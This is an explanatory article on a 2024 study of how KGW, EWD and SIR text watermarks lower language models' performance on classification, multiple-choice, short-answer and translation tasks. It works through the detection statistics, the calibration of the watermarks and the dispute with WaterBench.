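# How Text Watermarks Affect Language Model Task Performance: The Study by Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024)

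## How the tested watermarks work and how the study measured their cost

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output that lets software later recognize the text as machine-made. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024) measured how much worse models perform ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and translating, when their output is watermarked. They found that watermarks of realistic strength typically reduce a model's useful performance by 5 to 20%, and that an unlucky choice of secret key can eliminate it entirely on some classification tasks.

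Anirudh Ajith of Princeton University did the work during an internship at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, with Danish Pruthi of that institute and Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine. The paper appeared in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Most earlier evaluations had judged watermarks by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity is a poor measure of whether an answer is right, since a translation can read smoothly and still give the wrong year.

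### The KGW watermark

A language model writes one token, a word or a fragment of a word, at a time. It chooses each token from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The program then either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy choice, or samples one at random according to these probabilities.

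Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to mark text between the logits and the choice. Other researchers call it KGW, after the first three authors. In the version that Ajith and colleagues tested, each step runs as follows:

1. A hash function combines the previous token with a secret number, the hash key, to produce a seed for a random number generator.
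2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the program chooses a token from them in the usual way.

None of this requires retraining the model. Since the seed depends only on the key and the previous token, anyone with the key can rebuild every green list. The same previous token also always gives the same green list, which matters for tasks whose prompts all end the same way.

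Kirchenbauer and colleagues started from a simpler rule that banned red tokens outright. The ban makes detection easy but damages predictable text. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost certainly "Obama", but for some keys "Obama" is red. Adding δ is a softer alternative, and a group of later methods builds on it. *MarkLLM* (2024), which presents an open-source watermarking toolkit, calls watermarks that change the logits the "KGW family" and separates them from methods that alter only the random draw.

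The arithmetic is short. If the green tokens together hold a probability p before the bonus, they hold

p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p)

after it. For one of the models in the study, LLaMA 7B, the moderate KGW watermark has γ = 0.1 and δ = 2.13. Since e^2.13 is about 8.4, every green token becomes 8.4 times as likely relative to every red one. Suppose that the green list, a tenth of the vocabulary, also happens to hold a tenth of the probability. The bonus raises that share from 10% to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.90), or about 48%.

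That step has many plausible continuations. If a single red token instead holds 95% of the probability and the green list holds a tenth of the remaining 5%, the green share rises from 0.5% to only about 4%, and the model still picks the red token 92% of the time. A KGW watermark therefore acts mainly where entropy is high, meaning where the model spreads its probability widely. A clear favorite is even safer under greedy choice. With δ = 2.13, a red favorite loses its place only if it was less than 8.4 times as probable as the best green token.

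### Detection

The detector needs the text and the key. It rebuilds the green list for each position, counts the green tokens, and asks whether there are too many for chance. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in text written without the key. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with γ = 0.25, a passage of 36 tokens would be expected to contain 9 green tokens by chance. It contained 28, and the probability of that in unwatermarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion.

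With γ = 0.1, ordinary text of 50 tokens contains about 5 green ones, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A detector allowed to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts needs a z threshold of about 2.33, which corresponds to 9.9 green tokens, so it flags texts with 10 or more. This calculation assumes that the count is normally distributed, which is strictly valid only as the length of the text approaches infinity, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*. An exact binomial calculation gives a false-positive rate of 2.5% for a threshold of 10 green tokens, and the threshold must rise to 11 to bring the rate below 1%. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), which still uses a green-list scheme as one of three representative watermarks, avoids the approximation by computing the exact probability.

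At LLaMA 7B's moderate setting, the detector catches only 75% of watermarked texts of 50 tokens, because much of real text is too predictable for the bonus to change. If every step resembled the 48% case above, such a text would contain about 24 green tokens, and the detector would almost never miss it.

Longer watermarked texts are easier to detect. At a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of T, so a text four times as long has twice the z-score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked mostly with 200-token texts, which were long enough for a threshold of z = 4, or about 3 false alarms in 100,000.

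### EWD and SIR

The second scheme in the study, Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection (EWD), generates text exactly as KGW does. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, changed only the detector. Their reasoning was that a token the model was bound to choose is poor evidence either way, so the detector should give it little weight. They measure entropy at each position as the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of p / (1 + τp), where p is a token's probability and τ is a constant. The weight W of a position is, in their main version, this entropy minus its smallest possible value. A position where the model was certain therefore has a weight of zero. The new statistic is

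z′ = (sum of W over green tokens − γ·ΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ)·ΣW²),

which reduces to the KGW formula when all the weights are equal.

The gain is largest for computer code, where brackets and keywords leave little choice of the next token. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, the detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 11.5% with the KGW detector to 56.7% with EWD. On news text, KGW already detected 98.5%, which left almost no room for improvement. However, EWD has to run a language model over the text to obtain the entropies, ideally with the original prompt. When Lu and colleagues substituted a generic prompt, EWD lost much of its advantage on MBPP.

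EWD can therefore benefit the model's user only indirectly. A more sensitive detector reaches the same detection rate with a weaker bonus, which disturbs the text less.

The third scheme, SIR, comes from *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023). With KGW, a paraphrase replaces the preceding tokens, so the detector rebuilds different green lists. SIR reduces this problem by deriving the list from the meaning of all the preceding text. A separate language model converts that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. A small trained network then converts the embedding into a value for each token in the vocabulary, almost always close to +1 (green) or −1 (red). The detector averages these values over the text and checks whether the result is clearly above zero. After GPT-3.5 had rewritten the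 watermarked passages, SIR detected 74% of them at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 22.5 to 59% for three versions of KGW.

Two details of SIR affect comparisons with the other schemes. Its algorithm multiplies the +1 or −1 by δ, so green tokens gain δ, red tokens lose δ, and the gap between them is 2δ. A δ of 1.31 therefore produces a gap of 2.62, which is larger than KGW's 2.13. Training the small network also keeps γ near 0.5. Liu and colleagues show that a modified training objective can produce other values, such as 0.25, but a user cannot simply choose γ once the network is trained.

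### Models, tasks and calibration

The main experiments used LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B, which each have about 7 billion parameters. OPT dates from 2022 and the other two from 2023, so all three are several generations older and far weaker than the models in use in 2026. A smaller comparison added two somewhat stronger LLaMA models.

The authors chose nine datasets and sorted them into four types, expecting a watermark to act in a similar way within each type.

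| Task type | Datasets | How the model answers | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with fixed labels | SST-2 (sentiment), BoolQ (yes/no questions), CB (textual entailment) | The label with the highest probability | Accuracy |
| Multiple choice | HellaSwag (common sense), PIQA (physical common sense) | The option with the highest average log-probability per token | Accuracy |
| Short generation | SQuADv2, DROP (both reading comprehension) | A short free answer, by greedy choice | F1, the overlap with the words of a reference answer |
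| Long generation | WMT14 English–French, WMT20 English–German | A full translation | BLEU, the overlap with the phrases of a reference translation |

BoolQ and CB come from the benchmark collection *SuperGLUE* (2019). In CB, the model must decide whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Few items belong to the "neither" class, so *SuperGLUE* scores CB by both accuracy and an F1 averaged over the three classes. Ajith and colleagues used only accuracy. For the classification tasks, they also computed the expected score over randomly chosen hash keys, since one key may favor "Yes" and another "No".

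A comparison of three watermarks is fair only if all three are equally easy to detect, and using the same γ and δ does not guarantee that. The authors therefore defined three strengths by detection rate. The detector catches a light watermark 50% of the time, a moderate one 75% and a heavy one 95%, given 50 generated tokens and a 1% false positive rate. For each model and scheme, they had the model continue 200 prefixes from C4, a large collection of web text, and searched for the δ that reached each target. They repeated this search for KGW and EWD at γ values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They then measured perplexity on 200 other C4 snippets and, for each strength, kept the pair of γ and δ that raised it least.

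For the moderate watermark, which underlies most of the reported results, Ajith and colleagues arrived at these settings:

| Model | KGW | EWD | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.8B | γ = 0.25, δ = 1.21 | γ = 0.1, δ = 1.41 | γ ≈ 0.5, δ = 0.86 |
| LLaMA 7B | γ = 0.1, δ = 2.13 | γ = 0.1, δ = 1.72 | γ ≈ 0.5, δ = 1.31 |
| Mistral 7B | γ = 0.1, δ = 1.80 | γ = 0.1, δ = 1.50 | γ ≈ 0.5, δ = 1.02 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also found that a small green list, with γ = 0.1, gave the best trade-off between detection and perplexity. For LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, the KGW and EWD settings differ only in δ. The two schemes generate text in the same way, so any systematic difference between their task scores on those models must come from EWD's smaller bonus.

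This calibration is more careful than picking one plausible setting for everything, but it has weaknesses. A detection rate of 75% measured on 200 passages, one per prefix, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. "Moderate" also describes detectability only on open-ended web text, and a one-word answer to a BoolQ question is far too short for any of these detectors at any setting. Finally, the pair that changes perplexity least may not be the pair that harms answers least, since Ajith, Singh and Pruthi themselves conclude that perplexity fails to predict the losses on tasks.

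### The normalized score

Raw scores on the nine datasets are hard to compare, because guessing already earns 50% on a balanced yes/no task and next to nothing on translation. The study therefore reports how much of a model's margin over guessing survives the watermark:

normalized score = (watermarked score − guessing score) / (unwatermarked score − guessing score).

If a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly without a watermark and 77% with one, and guessing would give 50%, the normalized score is (77 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.90. A drop of three percentage points therefore appears as a 10% loss. For short answers and translations, guessing scores practically zero, so the normalized score is the watermarked score divided by the unwatermarked one.

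A score of 1 means that the watermark did not reduce the model's performance, and 0 means that the model does no better than chance. The score can fall below 0 if the watermark pushes the model toward a label that is rarely correct, and it can rise above 1 if the watermark happens to favor correct answers.

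## Why the loss differs between kinds of task

Ajith and colleagues found that, at moderate strength, KGW and EWD lowered the average normalized score by 10 to 20% on classification with fixed labels and by 5 to 10% on translation. Multiple choice usually lost 5 to 10%, and short answers lost up to 10% on one dataset and up to 15% on the other. SIR tended to lower scores more. Classification generally lost the most, even though a one-word label gives the watermark only one token to alter, because of how the program turns the model's probabilities into an answer.

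An earlier version of the paper, which covered only KGW on LLaMA 7B, gives average raw scores for all nine datasets at γ = 0.1 and δ = 2, close to the final version's moderate setting of δ = 2.13.

| Dataset | Metric | No watermark | KGW | Margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.73 | 21% |
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 8% |
| CB | Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.49 | 24% |
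| HellaSwag | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2% |
| PIQA | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 | 7% |
| SQuADv2 | F1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 7% |
| DROP | F1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 6% |
| English–French | BLEU | 0.31 | 0.27 | 13% |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.20 | 0.17 | 15% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded scores. A difference of 0.01 in the BoolQ score would change the column's value by 4 percentage points.

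### Classification with fixed labels

A BoolQ prompt contains a passage and a question, and might end with "Answer:". The next token the model generates is then the label, "Yes" or "No". Under KGW and EWD, prompts that end the same way get the same green list, so if "Yes" is red for the first question, it is red for all of them.

The watermark can change which label is more probable only if one is green and the other red. The green label then gains an advantage of δ on every question in the dataset. With δ = 2.13, this multiplies its odds against the red label by 8.4. Suppose the model considers "Yes" four times as likely as "No", but "Yes" is red and "No" is green. The watermark makes "No" 8.4/4 = 2.1 times as likely as "Yes", so the answer flips. A 10 to 1 preference for "Yes" would only shrink to 1.2 to 1. For OPT, which has a smaller δ of 1.21, the watermark reverses preferences for the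 red label that are weaker than about 3.4 to 1.

The colors of a few label tokens determine the outcome, so Ajith and colleagues computed the accuracy under every possible division of the labels into green and red instead of trying thousands of keys. The expected score is the average of these accuracies, weighted by the probability of each division, and the worst case is the lowest accuracy.

In a large vocabulary, each label is green with probability γ, almost independently of the others. OPT's moderate KGW setting has γ = 0.25, so the probability that a particular label is green and the other red is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi give this figure as the chance that the watermark reduces OPT to guessing on BoolQ. The opposite split is equally likely, so the two labels differ in color for 37.5% of keys. For the other 62.5%, the watermark has no effect on the choice between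 them.

The formula printed in the paper does not yield 19%. For a label set L of which n are green, it reads

C(|L|, n) · γⁿ · (1 − γ)^(|L| − n),

where C(|L|, n) is the number of ways to choose n labels out of |L|. This is the probability that some n labels are green, whichever they are. With two labels and one of them green, it gives 37.5%. The probability of one particular split is the same expression without the factor C(|L|, n), and the reported 19% matches that.

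A smaller green list makes bad splits rarer but no less harmful. At γ = 0.1, the setting for LLaMA and Mistral, each of the two splits has a 9% probability. In the LLaMA results, the worst-case accuracy at a given δ is the same for all four values of γ, because the bonus a green label receives does not depend on how many other tokens are green.

Almost no individual key therefore produces the average loss of 10 to 20%. On SST-2, 82% of keys leave LLaMA's accuracy at 0.79, while the worst split lowers it to 0.49. If the opposite split lowers accuracy about as much, the average is 0.74, close to the 0.73 in the table. The worst-case accuracy is still 0.49 when δ rises to 10, so a bonus of 2 already makes the model give nearly every review the same label. LLaMA's preferences are stronger on BoolQ, where the worst split leaves accuracy at 0.63 when δ = 2 and lowers it to 0.40 only when δ = 5.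 In the final version, the worst-case normalized scores of OPT and LLaMA drop to about zero on some tasks, and all three watermarks can cause such drops.

Accuracy on CB can fall much further because only 6% of its examples belong to the class "neither". If that label is green and the other two are red, the watermark pushes the model toward an answer that is almost always wrong. With γ = 0.25, this split has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75², or 14%. In the worst case, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.12, a normalized score of about −1, which means it ended up about as far below chance (one third) as it had been above it.

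The split depends on the last token of the prompt as well as on the key, so the phrase "unlucky key" is slightly misleading. A user who rewords the end of the prompt gets a new split. A company that uses a single key for all its customers therefore cannot pick a safe one, because at γ = 0.25 any key will separate "Yes" from "No" after roughly three in eight prompt endings. The argument is less certain for SIR, which derives its list from the meaning of the whole preceding text. Under SIR, labels keep their colors across prompts only if the prompts have similar embeddings, as they may when long shared instructions and worked examples make up most of each prompt.

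The average loss is large because the label is only one token long. A shared split also cannot explain it. If every question drew its own split, some would be answered wrongly whichever key was used, but the accuracy averaged over all keys would be the same.

### Multiple choice

HellaSwag and PIQA have much longer answers. The options average 34 words in HellaSwag and 17 in PIQA, and the program picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token. For an option of T tokens, G of them green, the watermark changes that average by

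δ · G/T − (average of ln Z), with Z = p·e^δ + 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the green list held at each step before the bonus. The first term is the gain from green tokens. The second arises because softmax must scale all probabilities back to a sum of 1.

In a long option, G/T is close to γ. With γ = 0.1 and 34 tokens, the standard deviation of G/T is about 5 percentage points, which shifts the average log-probability by 0.11 at δ = 2.13. For a single token, the standard deviation is 30 points and the shift is 0.64. Long options therefore all shift by nearly the same amount, usually downward, and their ranking mostly stays the same. In the earlier LLaMA experiments, the watermarked model chose the same option as the original in 93% of examples at moderate strength. Accuracy fell by only one or two points because some of the changed choices went from wrong to right.

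Ajith and colleagues tested the explanation by grouping HellaSwag examples by average option length. The model's ranking of its preferred options changed less often when the options were longer, as the formula predicts. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of length, because examples with long options may also differ in other ways, such as topic or how clearly one option is best.

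In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Pierre Fernandez and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about the test itself. They wrote that comparing the likelihoods of preset options "makes little sense" for a watermark, which acts only when a model generates text. They evaluated only free-form answers, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) does the same for question answering, mathematics and code.

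The objection is weaker against the classification results. A model that must reply with one word by greedy choice writes its most probable token, which will usually be the label the likelihood comparison selects. The objection is much stronger against HellaSwag and PIQA, because a chatbot typically answers a multiple-choice question by writing a letter, not by scoring several 34-word endings. The letters A to D are single tokens that recur in every question, so if every prompt ended the same way, they would be exposed to the same splits as "Yes" and "No". The small losses on these two datasets are therefore poor evidence that watermarked chatbots handle multiple-choice questions well.

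### Short answers

In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model reads a passage and writes an answer of a few words. At moderate watermark strength, F1 fell by up to 10% on SQuADv2 and up to 15% on DROP, where SIR did especially badly. Answers in DROP are often counts or the results of calculations, and changing a single token can make them entirely wrong.

Ajith and colleagues expected larger losses on such short outputs. They attribute the mild result to greedy decoding, where the watermark replaces a top-ranked red token only if a green token's logit is less than δ below it. As evidence, they sorted LLaMA's logits at every step of its SQuADv2 answers, averaged them by rank, and found that the top few were far higher than the rest.

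That curve shows that the watermark will seldom promote an arbitrary token, but not that the first choice leads the second by more than δ, and the second and third choices are the most likely wrong answers. An average over all steps also hides the minority of steps where two candidates are nearly tied. Even at those steps, the small green list gives some protection. If γ = 0.1 and one rival is within δ of the first choice, the chance that the first choice is red and the rival green is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. With three such rivals, the chance that the first choice is red and at least one rival is green rises to 24%. The size of the green list may therefore account for part of the resilience that the authors attribute to the model's confidence.

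More recent evidence suggests that models are often uncertain about the tokens that state facts. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 questions about numbers, dates, identifiers and other facts, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and compared their replies with and without a watermark. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, a newer model than those in the 2024 study, KGW reduced factual accuracy by 2.1 percentage points at a detection rate of 50% and by 12.9 points at 90%, both with a false positive rate of 1%. Accuracy fell most on questions about numbers and dates.

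Ye and colleagues also tested SWEET, a variant of KGW that leaves low-entropy tokens unmarked. If the tokens that state facts were usually predictable, SWEET should have done them little harm. Instead, it lowered the score by 15.0 points at the 90% detection rate, slightly more than KGW did. The greedy-choice explanation holds for tokens the model is nearly certain of, but the model is evidently less certain of many names, numbers and dates.

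### Long output

A translation has many more tokens than a short answer, so the watermark has more chances to change one. If each token had a 2% chance of changing, a three-token answer would be unchanged 94% of the time, but a 50-token translation only 36% of the time. The model also predicts each token from the ones before it, so one change can lead to others.

In translation, BLEU fell by only 5 to 10% under KGW and EWD and by up to 15% under SIR. The earlier LLaMA results show somewhat larger losses for KGW, 13% for French and 15% for German. A watermark's effects accumulate less in translation because the source sentence limits what the model can sensibly write and each output is fairly short. Only the earlier version of the paper included summarization, where the score on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text, fell from 0.26 to 0.21, or by about 19%.

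One of the published translations shows that such scores track meaning only loosely. The English sentence describes banks cooperating with regulators who are investigating a market "where $5.3bn changes hands each day". Without a watermark, LLaMA's French version had "5,3 téraoctets" (5.3 terabytes) of transactions a day. With a moderate watermark, it had "5,300 milliards de dollars" instead of terabytes, and "autorités" (authorities) instead of regulators.

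Ajith, Singh and Pruthi present the example as a sign that factual errors appear as the watermark grows stronger. They translate the new amount back into English as $5.3 trillion, a thousand times the source's figure. But French uses a decimal comma, so a strict reader would take "5,300 milliards" as 5.3 billion, which is correct. The human reference translation has "5,3 billions", which contradicts the source because a French *billion* is an English trillion. The watermark changed the meaning of the sentence but also removed the most obvious error. The heavy watermark, by contrast, made the model repeat the phrase "parmi lesquels on compte" over and over.

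BLEU would penalize "autorités" because the reference has "régulateurs", although the substitution hardly matters to a reader. It would deduct little for a wrong amount in an otherwise matching sentence. A BLEU loss of 5 to 10% could therefore reflect mostly harmless rewording or include a few serious mistakes.

Ye and colleagues found more direct evidence that small changes accumulate. In their example, a model writes "session" instead of "meeting", draws less on the source as a result, and then gives a date as May 21 instead of May 12. To separate such indirect effects from direct ones, they turned the watermark off only for tokens that carry facts. At the 90% detection rate, LLaMA 3.1 8B then lost 2.4 percentage points under KGW instead of 12.9, so most of the errors came from direct interference with the factual tokens.

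The researchers then placed the same question earlier or later among several that the model had to answer in one reply. The exemption helped about equally at every position, but the remaining error grew with the length of the preceding text and exceeded the error removed by the exemption after about 70 tokens. The model's attention to the relevant words in the passage also declined, far more than it did without a watermark. The exemption does not perfectly separate direct competition between tokens from accumulated effects, since green tokens outside the protected set still receive their bonus and can displace a correct name or number. But that competition should be about equally strong early and late in a reply, so the growth of the remaining error suggests that the watermark's effects accumulate.

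## How strength, scheme, model and scoring change the measured loss

### Scoring

In *Performance Trade-offs of Watermarking Large Language Models*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) called KGW's average effect on classification "negligible". In the final paper, a year later, they put the loss at 10 to 20% because they scored nearly the same results differently.

The 2023 preprint reported raw accuracy. On SST-2, the moderate watermark lowered LLaMA 7B's accuracy by 6 points, from 0.79 to 0.73, which is a 21% cut in its margin over guessing. The preprint covered five classification datasets, including two for textual entailment, MNLI and RTE, that the final paper omitted. On average across all five, accuracy fell by about 4 points and the margin over guessing fell by 19%, near the top of the range published later.

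The normalized score can make small changes look large when a model is barely better than chance. On MNLI, which has three classes, LLaMA scored only 0.42 without a watermark, so a 2-point drop removed 23% of its margin over chance. The normalized score also depends on which baseline is used for guessing. On BoolQ, the worst split of the labels with δ = 10 left an accuracy of 0.39. A bonus that large makes the model choose the green label almost every time, so that label must be correct for about 39% of the questions, and always giving the other answer would score about 0.61. Against that baseline, the moderate watermark's drop from 0.74 to 0.72 removes 15% of the margin, compared with 8% against a baseline of 0.50.

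The reported translation losses fell from 13 and 15% in the preprint to 5 to 10% in the final paper, although the model was the same and the KGW settings were nearly identical. Scoring cannot explain the drop, since guessing scores zero in translation. Rounding cannot explain it either, because the normalized score for English–German is at most 0.90 based on the preprint's figures and 0.92 in the final paper. Something else in the experiments must have changed, perhaps the prompts, the test sentences or the hash keys.

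### Strength

The meaning of "heavy" also changed between the two versions. In the preprint, light, moderate and heavy meant δ = 1, 2 and 5, all with γ = 0.1. At that γ, a 100-token text would contain an average of 10 green tokens by chance. The preprint's z-scores correspond to averages of about 17, 27 and 61 green tokens for the three settings.

The preprint's results for LLaMA 7B at γ = 0.1 show how differently the tasks respond to a growing bonus:

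| δ | SST-2 (accuracy) | HellaSwag (accuracy) | DROP (F1) | English–French (BLEU) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 2,847.8 |

Average accuracy on SST-2 stops falling at δ = 2, because the keys that make one label green and the other red have by then lowered accuracy nearly as far as they can. Translation quality has no such floor. At δ = 5, a green token can replace the model's preferred red token even when the red one is up to 148 times as likely, and nine in ten tokens are red.

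Perplexity tracks neither pattern well. The lightest watermark raised perplexity by only 4% but reduced the margin on SST-2 by 14%, while raising δ from 2 to 5 more than tripled perplexity and left the SST-2 result unchanged. *OpenStamp* (2026), which presents a watermark for open-source models, argues for testing task accuracy directly, in part because perplexity is unreliable.

The size of the green list also affects the loss, and the effect changes direction as δ grows. At δ = 2, English–French BLEU was 0.27 for γ = 0.1, 0.24 for 0.25, 0.23 for 0.5 and 0.26 for 0.75. This pattern fits the probability that the model's first choice is red and a particular rival is green. That probability is γ(1 − γ), or 9% at γ = 0.1, 19% at 0.25, 25% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.75. At δ = 10, the bonus practically bans red tokens, so a larger green list helps by leaving the model more words to use. BLEU was 0.09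 for γ = 0.75 and 0.00 for γ = 0.1.

In the final paper, strength refers to the detection rate on 50 tokens. For English–German translation by LLaMA 7B under KGW, the normalized score was 0.93 with a light watermark (50% detection), 0.92 with a moderate one (75%) and 0.76 with a heavy one (95%). The loss therefore barely changed from light to moderate strength, but tripled from 8 to 24% between moderate and heavy. A likely reason is that the texts that are hardest to detect are the most predictable ones, which need a large bonus to produce enough green tokens. SIR did much worse at heavy strength, with normalized scores of 0.26 to 0.50 across the tasks.

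Even so, KGW's heavy watermark in the final paper is far milder than the preprint's. In the preprint, δ = 5 cut the English–German score by 90%, from 0.20 to 0.02.

### The dispute over WaterBench

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger losses on a benchmark of nine tasks, including factual questions, summarization, code completion and open-ended instructions. It tested four watermarks, including KGW and the ban on red tokens that KGW developed from. At a detection rate of 95%, the overall scores of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and InternLM, fell by 60 to 73%. At a detection rate of 70%, Llama 2's score fell by 31 to 49%.

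Performance fell most on open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compared each Llama 2 answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Llama 2's answers won 54.7% of the comparisons without a watermark, 19% with KGW at the 70% detection rate, and 0.6% with KGW at the 95% rate.

In the final version of their paper, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi object that the settings in *WaterBench* were arbitrary. Tu and colleagues did follow a rule, searching for a γ and δ that reached the target detection rate while staying as close as possible to each method's defaults. But the rule does not favor settings that preserve text quality. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the best available trade-offs would be more accurate, and cite the computation required as a reason for not doing this.

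Ajith, Singh and Pruthi compared two KGW settings with similar detection rates, one with γ = 0.1 and δ = 10 and the other with γ = 0.25 and δ = 15. The overall scores were close, at 10.7 and 11.0, but the choice of setting affected which tasks appeared to suffer. The first setting did better on factual questions (7.7 against 4.7) and worse on long answers (9.9 against 13.0).

Both settings are extreme, which is a more serious problem. A δ of 10 multiplies a green token's odds by about 22,000, compared with 8.4 for the moderate KGW watermark on LLaMA 7B. The first setting reduced English–French BLEU to 0.00 in the preprint.

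The benchmark's own tasks probably pushed the settings that far. Tu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over all nine tasks, and the reference answers to the factual questions are only about two or three tokens long. Even if every one of T tokens is green, the z-score cannot exceed

√(T(1 − γ)/γ).

With γ = 0.1, two green tokens give a z-score of 4.2, just above the benchmark's usual threshold of 4. Watermarks can therefore be detected in answers this short, but only if nearly every token is green, which requires a very large bonus.

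At the 70% detection rate, the KGW setting was γ = 0.75 and δ = 15, with a threshold of 4.2. A text then needs at least 53 tokens to be detectable, so the detector caught none of the short factual answers but 92% of the summaries. The detection rate was lower because short texts went undetected, not because the bonus was smaller. A δ of 15 multiplies a green token's odds by more than 3 million, which makes KGW almost identical to a ban on red tokens. The two methods had nearly the same overall score (18.6 for KGW and 18.4 for the ban).

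The losses in *WaterBench* are real, but they come from watermarks that almost forbid red tokens, so they do not contradict the much smaller losses that Ajith and colleagues measured with watermarks tuned to detect 50-token passages of ordinary prose.

### Scheme

At moderate strength on LLaMA 7B, EWD's smaller bonus (δ = 1.72, against 2.13 for KGW) reduced the loss slightly, giving an average normalized score of 0.94, against 0.92 for KGW. The comparison is less direct on OPT, where EWD has a larger δ than KGW (1.41 against 1.21) but a smaller green list (γ = 0.1 against 0.25).

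SIR averaged only 0.79 on LLaMA 7B. SIR's training keeps γ near 0.5, so Ajith and colleagues tested whether the size of its green list caused the low score. When they set γ to 0.5 for KGW and EWD as well, both averages fell only to 0.90. Green list size can therefore account for about 2 of the 13 points between KGW and SIR, and 4 of the 15 between EWD and SIR.

Two features of SIR may explain some of the remaining 11 points. Its gap of 2.62 between green and red tokens can make greedy decoding choose a green token over a red one that was almost 14 times as probable. SIR's lists also change slowly. Liu and colleagues consider it unnecessary to recompute the list for every new token, because one more token rarely changes the text's meaning much. A word needed for the answer may therefore stay red for many positions. KGW reassigns the word's color after each different token, so the model may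 soon have another chance to write it.

Perplexity did not predict these losses. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found that SIR-watermarked text had slightly lower perplexity than KGW-watermarked text.

Some of SIR's published scores look more like the output of a formula than like measurements. With a heavy SIR watermark, the normalized score is exactly 0.50 on both BoolQ and SST-2 for all three main models. Six independent measurements would hardly agree so well, but a short calculation gives the same number. Two labels get different colors with probability

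1 − γ² − (1 − γ)²,

which is 0.50 when γ = 0.5. If the bonus is strong enough, the model then always gives the green label. Always answering "Yes" and always answering "No" have accuracies that add up to 100%, so they average 50%, a normalized score of 0. When the labels share a color, the score stays at 1. The average over all keys is therefore 0.50, whichever model is used.

The preprint's KGW results fit this reasoning. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 10, accuracy on BoolQ was 0.62, halfway between 0.74 without a watermark and the 0.50 expected from guessing. If the SIR entries do come from this calculation, they are weak evidence of how SIR affects classification in practice, because the calculation requires labels to keep their colors across all prompts, which SIR does not guarantee.

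### Model

The stronger models LLaMA 13B and LLaMA 2 7B lost less on average than LLaMA 7B, as expected if stronger models are more often sure of the next token. But LLaMA 13B did worse than LLaMA 7B on DROP under all three schemes, and its normalized score on SQuADv2 was slightly lower. One possible explanation is that a stronger model gets additional questions right, but only by a small margin. Those answers raise the unwatermarked score and are the easiest for a watermark to overturn.

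*WaterBench* similarly compares the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. Under KGW at the 95% detection rate, the overall loss was 62% for the smaller model and 58% for the larger one. With the larger model, the loss on long answers fell from 53% to 30%, but the loss on factual questions rose from 57% to 80%.

That last figure deserves little weight. Under a variant of KGW that Tu and colleagues call V2, the loss on factual questions instead fell from 37% for the smaller model to 5% for the larger one. They say V2 differed from KGW in their experiments mainly in how the detector computes z, which cannot affect the answers. The difference between 80% and 5% must therefore come mostly from the choice of γ and δ, or from chance.

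A stronger model may also need a stronger watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) covers a different use, in which a model rewrites existing text to add a watermark. Within each model family, larger models preserved the meaning better at comparable watermark strengths, but their text was harder to make strongly detectable. The Gemma 3 models hardly ever produced strongly detectable text, even at the smallest sizes, because their output was so predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not fix this for large models. To reach a fixed detection rate, a more confident model may therefore need a larger δ, which would offset part of its advantage.

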